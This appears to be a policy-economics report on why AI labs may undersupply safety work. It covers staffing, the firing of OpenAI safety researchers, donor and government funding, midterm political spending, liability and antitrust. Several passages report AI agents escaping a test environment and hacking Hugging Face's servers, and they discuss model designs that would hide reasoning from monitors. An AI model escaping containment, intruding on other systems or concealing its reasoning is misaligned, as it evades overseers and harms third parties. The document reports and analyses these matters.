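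David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, compared AI labs with the nuclear power and aviation industries. As Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* explains, those industries learned through disasters to build in backups, so that one failed machine or human error would not cause a tragedy. Robinson argued that OpenAI and other labs have far less redundancy, even though losing control of an AI could do more harm than any single meltdown.

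We can't tell from the best-known recent accident which structure works better. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI still had a central Preparedness team, but it did not prevent the escape. Later reports described similar behaviour by models from Anthropic and from Meta, which had broken up its own central team in 2023.

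But OpenAI reorganised at a bad time, changing reporting lines within weeks of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of OpenAI's alignment teams was messy. Even a change to a better structure distracts people while they work out who is responsible for what.

A company could combine arrangements by putting most of its safety staff in product and research teams and keeping a small independent group with the power to delay a release. Microsoft tried to combine a central office that set rules with specialists who helped designers apply them. In 2023 it kept the office and dismissed the specialists, whereas OpenAI has been moving its specialists closer to the builders.

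### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). Tech Times UK reported the firings the next morning in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). The researchers made their case in a public letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day.

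Balesni and Korbak had been trying to preserve monitorability, people's ability to follow a model's reasoning. Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and OpenAI's investigators used these written steps to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. During the summer, staff at several companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Such models might be more capable, but they would be harder to supervise.

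A lab that alone turned down designs that hide a model's reasoning might lose customers to a rival that pursued them. Balesni and some colleagues therefore proposed in August that companies jointly agree not to pursue such designs, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. After firing Balesni, OpenAI's research leaders said they too thought monitorability required an industry-wide commitment.

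The dispute is about what the researchers told people outside the company. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI suspected that the three researchers had passed details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had been chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to him to disappear.

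OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter, and that the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify the information involved.

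The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Their individual accounts differ:

- Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the testing organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack and had brought in Greenblatt to help. He says OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, and gave no details.
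- Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests" as a corporation. Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule to get help with a safety problem, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against critics. Korbak said that disappearing messages were a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Evidence that OpenAI tolerated them from employees who were not pressing for outside oversight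 would support the researchers' account. The company's account would be stronger if there were proof that one of the three had passed on a secret design.

Losing three people removes about 1.5 per cent of the 200 safety staff Kolter described, but the effect on those who remain could be larger. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. If the remaining 197 people each shared a tenth less with outside researchers, the loss would be the same as if about 20 of them stopped sharing entirely.

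OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and later described a pilot that placed METR and Redwood researchers inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic announced in October that it would give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, except to the architecture, or internal design, of its models. Outsiders may need to see the architecture to judge whether it hides a model's reasoning, but that information would also be valuable to a rival.

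### The reasons people gave for resigning

Safety researchers who resigned gave different reasons for leaving. Steven Adler, whose departure from OpenAI became public in January 2025, called the race to AGI a risky gamble, according to Fortune (2025). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He didn't name a specific cause, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

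Sharma's warning went beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026). His departure therefore took a safety researcher out of the field, at least for a time, whereas Jan Leike continued similar research after he left OpenAI. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI the same week as Sharma's announcement because of its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that the revenue would tempt the company to exploit what users had confided. Her complaint was about commercial pressure and had little to do with research on controlling advanced AI.

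Entrepreneur magazine counted departures from xAI as part of the same wave. Their significance for safety is harder to judge because xAI has not disclosed how many of its employees work on safety.

Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack in late August 2026. He warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His statement spread widely, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI afterwards endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research. Other events, including the attack, were pushing them the same way, so we can't credit the change to him alone. But resigning can contribute more to restraint than staying, even though it lowers the safety headcount.

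Robinson gave the most detailed explanation. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its preparedness framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care.

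Robinson blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He was criticising iterative deployment, the method of releasing models and patching them afterwards, for which the founders of Mechanize had praised OpenAI. He wanted companies to draw on safety experts from other fields and, before building much more capable models, to develop the science needed to make models choose safely when nobody is watching.

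If Robinson is right, OpenAI's problem is partly overconfidence. Making a company pay for all the harm it causes would not fully solve this, because managers who think the chance of a disaster is one in 10,000 will spend too little on safety if it is really one in 100. Overconfidence also differs from free riding, because a manager who expects his own engineers to fix every fault in time is not relying on another lab.

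OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so that summer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the pause in August along with new security measures after the Hugging Face attack. The pause was short, and OpenAI also had a selfish reason to secure its systems, but it is still an example of a leading lab slowing down during a race.

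Senior people outside safety also left OpenAI. Axios named seven senior people who had left full-time posts by mid-August 2026. Four had worked on safety, ethics or the company's mission: Heidecke, Agarwal, Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. The other three were the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, who had taken leave for health reasons and stayed on as an adviser. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders before going public. Another linked the new leadership to Brockman's wish to overtake Anthropic in business sales, a goal that could draw attention away from safety even if nobody intended that.

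### Hiring rarely makes the news

The press covers dissolved teams and resignation letters, but usually not steady hiring. Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in a forum post in August 2024 that the company's AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024, which amounts to about 90 per cent in less than two years. Meanwhile, OpenAI lost about half of the staff who worked on similar problems.

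Anthropic gained from those losses by hiring Leike and John Schulman, although Schulman left after about six months to join Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. These moves made the news because both men were well known, while unknown graduates who join safety teams get no coverage.

Suppose a lab with 200 safety staff hires five more a month and loses three, so that it has 224 after a year. If two of the 36 people who left published essays about the dangers of AI, and the lab closed a team of seven by moving its members to other teams, a newspaper reader would have seen three signs of decline, even though the lab's safety staff had grown by 12 per cent.

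The title of Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, describes the August changes with a word that companies often use for job losses. Such wording can add to the impression of job cuts, but Constantin found no sign that any member of the team had lost a job.

Companies also skew the public record by advertising new programmes and saying little about unfilled vacancies. Google DeepMind's figures are self-reported and cover one team. A list of closures also makes a company look better if it had few safety teams to close. OpenAI could shut several specialised teams because it had set them up, whereas a lab that never had such teams would not appear on the list.

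### Testing the predictions against the changes

If competing labs undersupply safety, we should expect cuts where competition is fiercest and in safety work that mostly benefits outsiders. OpenAI's choice of teams fits the second prediction. Since 2024 it has closed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and mission alignment, and at least rearranged Preparedness. All four dealt mainly with the long-term future or with catastrophes that would hurt far more people than its customers. Its safety systems group, which works on guardrails and pre-release testing, lost its leader but continued.

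The market view predicts much the same pattern, because customers pay for guardrails and not for research on a distant danger. We therefore can't use OpenAI's reorganisations to decide which view is right. The two sides disagree about whether the work customers don't pay for is worth much more than it costs, and we can't learn that from what happens to a team.

The changes fit the prediction about competition less well. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $24 billion and Anthropic's was $9 billion, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team weeks later, when it still seemed far ahead. By the time it reorganised Preparedness, Anthropic had overtaken it, with annualised revenue of $47 billion in May against OpenAI's $40 billion in August. If a shrinking lead were the main cause, the closures should have come mostly after OpenAI fell behind. But revenue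 is only a rough measure of who is ahead, and a company can feel threatened long before a rival overtakes it.

Anthropic faces the same competition and has opened more of its work to METR. Its founders may care more about safety, or its customers may value its reputation for safety more. In either case, competing labs can make different choices under similar pressure. Microsoft's decision in 2023 suggests, however, that competitive pressure can still weaken safety work. The company dismissed staff who worked on the safety of its own products while its leaders were in a hurry to release new models. Under the market view, it would be expected to keep those staff.

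None of the companies justified a change by saying another lab would do the work. OpenAI said other teams within the company would do it. Its statement about monitorability implies that it doubts its rivals will hold back unless everyone commits to doing so. This doubt is closer to the fear of losing a race than to free riding.

Better evidence would be how many people and how much computing power each lab assigned to product safety and to long-term research before and after a reorganisation. If OpenAI's biology specialists now spend half their time helping to launch products, they have half as much time for research as before, even though the same people are still on the Preparedness team.

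## Whether donors, governments and campaigners make up the difference

Charities, governments and campaigners also do or fund safety work, so the world could have enough of it even if the labs supply too little. Anyone who leaves AI safety to others is relying on these groups as well as the labs. These groups' budgets have grown quickly since 2024, but they also have a free-rider problem, because every donor, government and voter benefits from safety work that somebody else pays for.

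### About 1,000 people outside the labs

The September 2025 survey that counted 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI also estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy research and campaigning. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. About 110 of the 1,100 worked at frontier labs, which leaves roughly 1,000 elsewhere.

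He looked for safety organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had. Readers objected that this counts the staff of safety organisations, not everyone who works on safety. It misses university researchers who study the subject without using the label, and one reader suspected that it also missed many Chinese institutes.

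Other errors make the total too high. The survey counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The survey also lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another.

The people the survey missed probably outnumber those it should not have counted. For example, it counted 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that it has recruited more than 100, although some of them may have joined after the survey. Even if the survey missed half of the field, only about 2,000 people would work on safety outside the labs, fewer than half as many as OpenAI employs.

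### What donors and governments pay

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

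Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years.

Britain's government is the most generous. Its 2025 Spending Review set aside £240 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which does not give the number of years the money would cover.

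The labs also contribute to shared funds. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to about 60 research projects in its first round, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The government expected a second round in summer 2026, but the institute later said a similar programme was unlikely that year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched an AI Safety Fund in 2023 with just over $10 million from the companies and charitable donors.

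| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | AI safety commitments in 2026, many lasting several years |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million ($88 million) | One year's budget |
| Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) | First round of grants |
| CAISI, the US government's testing centre | About $15 million | One year's budget, including a loan |
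| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Just over $10 million | Initial funding in 2023 |

(The dollar figures assume about $1.33 to the pound.)

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. Coefficient Giving's commitments for the whole year would cover 20 days of that spending, and the Frontier Model Forum's fund would cover about five hours.

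Outside funding looks much larger when compared with the labs' spending on safety alone. The 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four labs would cost $373 million a year at a generous $1 million each. If Coefficient Giving's grantees spend the $1 billion over two and a half years, that is $400 million a year, slightly more than the labs' estimated safety payroll. The comparison leaves out the labs' computing power, which could be worth more than the salaries. Still, outside funders, who pay for almost none of the world's AI development, may already pay for a large share of its safety research.

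More money might not produce much more research immediately. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on what it can achieve. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals because its staff needed the time to look for founders for organisations that didn't yet exist.

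### If a donor does the labs' work for them

A donor's gift can leave the total amount of safety work unchanged. In the four-lab example, the labs stop once the total reaches 10 units, no matter who did the work. If a donor pays for 4 units, the labs cut their own work from 10 units to 6. The donor has spent 40 without making anyone safer, and the labs have saved 40 between them.

| Units the donor pays for | Units the labs do | Total |
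|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 |

A gift raises the total only if it exceeds the 10 units the labs would have supplied. To reach 80 units, the best level for the world, the donor would have to pay for all 80, not just the missing 70.

Crowding out is complete only if the donor's work is identical to the labs' work and the gift is no larger than what the labs would have done without it. The labs must also know about the gift and care only about the total, not about their reputation or the satisfaction of contributing.

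These assumptions often don't hold for real safety work. Labs do very little of the research that no customer pays for, so they have little of it to cut. If they would have done only 1 unit of some kind of research, a gift that funds 4 units raises the total from 1 to 4, even if the labs stop doing their own. Donations should therefore displace the least lab research where the shortage is worst. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. No lab seems likely to have funded this otherwise.

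Outside testers don't profit from a model's release, so their tests provide reassurance that a lab can't get by checking itself. They may also add to the lab's work, since it has to fix the weaknesses they find.

Outside research can also make the labs' own work cheaper. Suppose the donor's 4 units include a tool that lowers the labs' cost per unit from 10 to 8. The labs now want a total of 12.5 units, so they do 8.5 themselves. If the tool lowered the cost to 7, they would want about 14.3 units and would do slightly more themselves than before the gift.

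Donors can also reduce the labs' safety work by drawing away their staff. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at frontier companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, and it looks for such founders through Project Tailwind. If a new organisation hires ten safety researchers, six of them from labs that don't replace them, the total number of safety researchers rises by only four. The six may still do more useful work in their new jobs.

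There is little evidence on whether the labs cut back when outsiders do more. The UK government quoted Mia Glaese of OpenAI as saying that the company's support for the Alignment Project "complements our internal alignment work". OpenAI contributed money to the fund when it could have left the cost to others. But a company that was also cutting its internal research would have no reason to say so in a press release.

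Google DeepMind's safety team grew by about 90 per cent in 2023 and 2024, while outside organisations were also growing. That is hard to reconcile with complete crowding out. But rising alarm about AI could have increased both, and the team might have grown even faster without the outside work.

Coefficient Giving's sudden increase in funding in 2026 would allow a better test. Researchers could compare the subjects that received the most new money with those that received little, and see whether the labs moved staff away from the better-funded subjects. They would need staffing figures that the labs have so far refused to publish.

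### When one donor can fill every gap

Donors can crowd each other out as well. In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which worked closely with Good Ventures, called this the "giver's dilemma". If two donors both want a charity to receive its full budget, each would rather the other paid, because that leaves more money for other causes. Each therefore has a reason to wait or to understate their enthusiasm.

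The temptation to free ride is greatest when one donor is much richer than the others. Suppose a charity needs $10 million and Coefficient Giving will pay whatever is missing. If a smaller donor gives $1 million, Coefficient Giving pays $9 million instead of $10 million, and the charity's budget stays the same. The smaller donor has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient Giving does with the $1 million it saved.

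If Coefficient Giving has another good project ready, the field still gains $1 million. But if it lacks the staff to assess one, the money may go unspent. A smaller donor can therefore add more by finding projects that Coefficient Giving has no time to consider. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. It also describes a training organisation that began making fast grants in 2026.

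Coefficient Giving has decided to spend more now, even though it expects a wave of new donors and so has a similar reason to wait. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use the new donors' money well.

Other donors don't seem to have withdrawn as Good Ventures gave more. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. That total includes other causes such as global health, so it is weak evidence about AI safety. None of these statements mentions a donor who held back because Coefficient Giving would pay, but such a donor would have little reason to announce it.

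Relying on one donor is also risky. If Good Ventures stopped giving, grantees would have to find roughly $1 billion a year elsewhere or cut their plans.

### The few and the many

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and benefit 200 million people by $10 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having.

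A company that spends $10 million to fight the rule comes out ahead if the spending raises the chance of defeating it by more than 5 percentage points. A citizen who gives $10 to support the rule would break even only if that donation turned certain defeat into certain victory. The companies may therefore win even though the public has twice as much at stake.

Large groups can overcome free riding by giving their members benefits that outsiders don't get. A trade union may offer insurance, for example, and a professional association may publish a journal. People also give to causes out of conviction, without calculating what they will get back, and the theory explains such gifts less well.

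Mancur Olson also expected the member of a group with the most to gain to pay more than its share, while smaller members benefit from its spending. This fits Good Ventures fairly well, but not governments. The United States has the most frontier labs and a far larger economy than Britain, so Olson would expect it to be the main provider of public testing.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a $10 million loan, which brings the total to about $15 million. It reports that CAISI's British counterpart has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Relative to the size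 of its economy, Britain spends more than 40 times as much.

Americans benefit from this British spending because fixing a weakness in a model protects users in every country. The safety reports released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found.

American politics explains CAISI's position better than a decision to rely on Britain. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which wants more government work on AI safety.)

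Some members of Congress want to spend more. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year. But at a House hearing, he told Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more money.

Obernolte had earlier withdrawn an amendment to provide the $100 million. Transformer's sources blamed the withdrawal on a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million. In late November Congress had not agreed on a 2027 budget, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

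Technology companies have also asked taxpayers to pay for more testing. Before the October budget, the trade body techUK requested extra money for the British institute (techUK, *Budget Bytes*, 2026). Its members benefit when public testing makes customers trust AI. They would be free riding only if they did less testing of their own as a result.

### Political spending in 2026

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested the argument about small and large groups. The main instruments were super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

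Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation of AI, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Federal Election Commission records cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its rival, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Public First Action, the non-profit behind it, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

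Opponents of AI regulation did not easily outspend its supporters in the midterms. Public First, which supports regulation, put its own spending at more than $63 million, while Leading the Future, which opposes it, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Mancur Olson's argument would predict a large advantage for the opponents if the public had to pay for the campaign for regulation in small donations.

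But a small group also provided much of the money for regulation. Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million by July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Scripps News put the company's share of donations at half, which is probably too high. Anthropic gave $20 million of Public First Action's first $80 million, so its second $20 million would have raised its share to at most 40 per cent.

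*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic required the non-profit not to spend Anthropic's gift on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work lets it spend more of its remaining donations on campaigning.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, including groups on both sides. The centre campaigns against large political donations, but its finding matches the theory's prediction about who pays. The theory does not predict that these donors will agree with one another, since a company that wants common rules, whether out of concern for safety or to burden its competitors, can have as much at stake as one that opposes them.

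One congressional primary shows how spending by one side can increase spending by the other. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI regulation law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him, according to NDTV Profit. Together, the two networks spent more on the primary than CAISI receives in a year.

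Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers told Axios that donors were reacting to the campaigns against supporters of regulation. Giving more because opponents are spending differs from free riding, in which donors give less because their allies are spending. Meanwhile, Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested.

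According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes over the whole election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Not all of this money concerned AI, but Andreessen and Horowitz have plainly taken part in the politics of AI themselves.

Voters can influence the result without donating. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of them thought AI would do society more harm than good. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and campaign finance experts thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

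The election results are limited evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and at least 41 won, but many were in safe seats. Public First backed 17, and ten won. Backing a candidate also did not guarantee that candidate's support on policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

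Even so, opponents of regulation have an easier task in Congress. A new law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and opponents need to block it at only one of these points. Supporters of regulation can therefore spend more, win more public support and still fail to get a law.

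## Rules and agreements that would make developers contribute

People who agree that developers do too little about safety propose very different laws. Some would make developers pay for the damage their models cause, while others would fund more research or limit how fast AI can advance. Each proposal assumes a different reason why developers do too little, so a law could work as intended and still leave most of the danger in place.

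### Making developers pay for damage

Liability deals with harm to people who are not customers. If a company has to compensate everyone its models hurt, it has as much reason to prevent the harm as the victims do, provided they can prove their case and the company can afford to pay.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep the existing rule that companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. In a November 2026 essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that obeying new AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits, but that lawsuits alone would not make AI safe. Representative Ro Khanna had called in September for mandatory liability and criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). With criminal penalties, managers would still fear prison even if the damages exceeded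 what their company could pay.

Compulsory insurance is another way round that limit. The earlier company, worth $200 billion, could remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster for $1.5 billion, but refused because the precaution was worth only $1 billion to it. Suppose the law requires it to buy $200 billion of insurance on top of its own assets. An insurer that prices the risk accurately will cut the premium by $1 billion if the company takes the precaution. The precaution is then worth $2 billion to the company, so it goes ahead, even though the policy would cover only 2 per cent of the damage.

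Insurance gives a company a reason to contribute to safety only if the insurer can tell how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. It can also make a company less careful because somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit this by making customers pay part of each loss, monitoring them, and refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules.

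Insurers have a mixed record in other industries, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Some have enforced safety codes, paid for research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking.

Insurers could also fund research that no lab would pay for alone. Suppose each of four labs has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost its insurer $20 billion. A new safety method would cost $300 million to develop and would halve that chance. This would reduce expected claims by $100 million at each lab, so no lab could recover the cost through a lower premium. One insurer covering all four would save $400 million and pay for the research. If two insurers covered two labs each, each would save only $200 million, less than the research costs, and would rather wait for the other to fund it.

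Trout considers safety research funded jointly by insurers to be close to a public good. He proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few major developers against catastrophes and leave smaller accidents to the market and the courts. He doubts that such an insurer would appear without a legal mandate. Under his proposal, a developer could not meet that mandate through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the paper.

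Trout and Amodei favour different liability rules. Trout thinks insurance works best if developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless, or if the law makes one party responsible for all the harm. Amodei would make developers pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under Amodei's rule, an insurer would have to guess what a court would consider careless, which is difficult while experts disagree about how much testing is enough.

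Liability and insurance still leave developers with a reward for finishing first. In the earlier example of a developer competing for a $300 billion market, a month's head start raised its expected gain by $15 billion. The developer would still hurry even if that added $1 billion to its insurance premium.

### Joint research and antitrust law

Labs could solve much of the spillover problem by sharing the cost of research. In the four-lab example, labs that decided together would do 40 units of safety work instead of 10. They may hesitate to cooperate because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

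US courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, but judge most others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that joint safety research could qualify for the second, more lenient treatment under an existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That law also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss.

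In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead thinks legal uncertainty can still deter labs from cooperating. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Anthropic had asked for guidance on safety work that year, according to Felstead.

Labs have cooperated despite antitrust law. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated the safety of each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suggests that they may have excluded unreleased models because they feared regulators, although each also had commercial reasons to hide those models from a rival. The big developers have also pooled money through the Frontier Model Forum's safety fund, so antitrust law is unlikely to be the main reason that the fund started with only about $10 million.

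Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to restraint. If labs agreed to stop developing any model that failed a safety test, a court could treat the agreement as a restriction on output, which the research law does not protect. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to start assisting it. Felstead thinks keeping this promise could break the law because the other company would have to agree to the help. Mikita Balesni's proposal that companies jointly give up designs that hide a model's reasoning might raise a similar question.

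Congress could allow such agreements for specific dangers and a limited time. It could also copy the antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Labs can already ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Whether they ask would show how much antitrust law deters them from cooperating.

Some restrictions are worth keeping because companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to raise prices. Gan would distinguish agreements about safety standards and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output.

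### Subsidies and compulsory spending

Governments can also pay for research themselves. In the four-lab example, though, a government that spent 100 on ten units of safety work would only replace the labs' own ten. If it instead paid half of the labs' costs, each unit would cost a lab 5, and the labs would do 20 units at the same cost to the government.

A subsidy encourages labs to do more safety work, whereas giving them finished work lets them do less of their own. The government would have to pay seven-eighths of the cost to reach 80 units, the best level for the world. Labs would have a reason to claim the subsidy for product safety work they would have done anyway, so it should cover only research they publish.

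A law could instead make every lab spend a fixed share of its budget on safety. No lab could then free ride by spending less, but somebody would have to define safety spending. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power for safety, but nobody had settled how to calculate that share. Staff counts also depend on the definition. About 4.4 per cent of OpenAI's staff work on safety by the broad count and 0.3 per cent by the narrow one, so a rule requiring 4 per cent of staff to work on safety could change nothing at OpenAI if it used the broad definition.

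Requiring labs to spend money on safety would do little to curb the race, since labs in Gan's model respond by putting more computing power into capability research as well.

### What six companies promised at the White House

The best-known agreement between developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

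The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised to do four things:

1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator check them as well.
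4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The "Super Intelligence" safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

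Companies can also choose how strictly outsiders check them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. An auditor who finds too many faults could lose the work to a more lenient one, and the public might never know because the companies don't have to publish the results.

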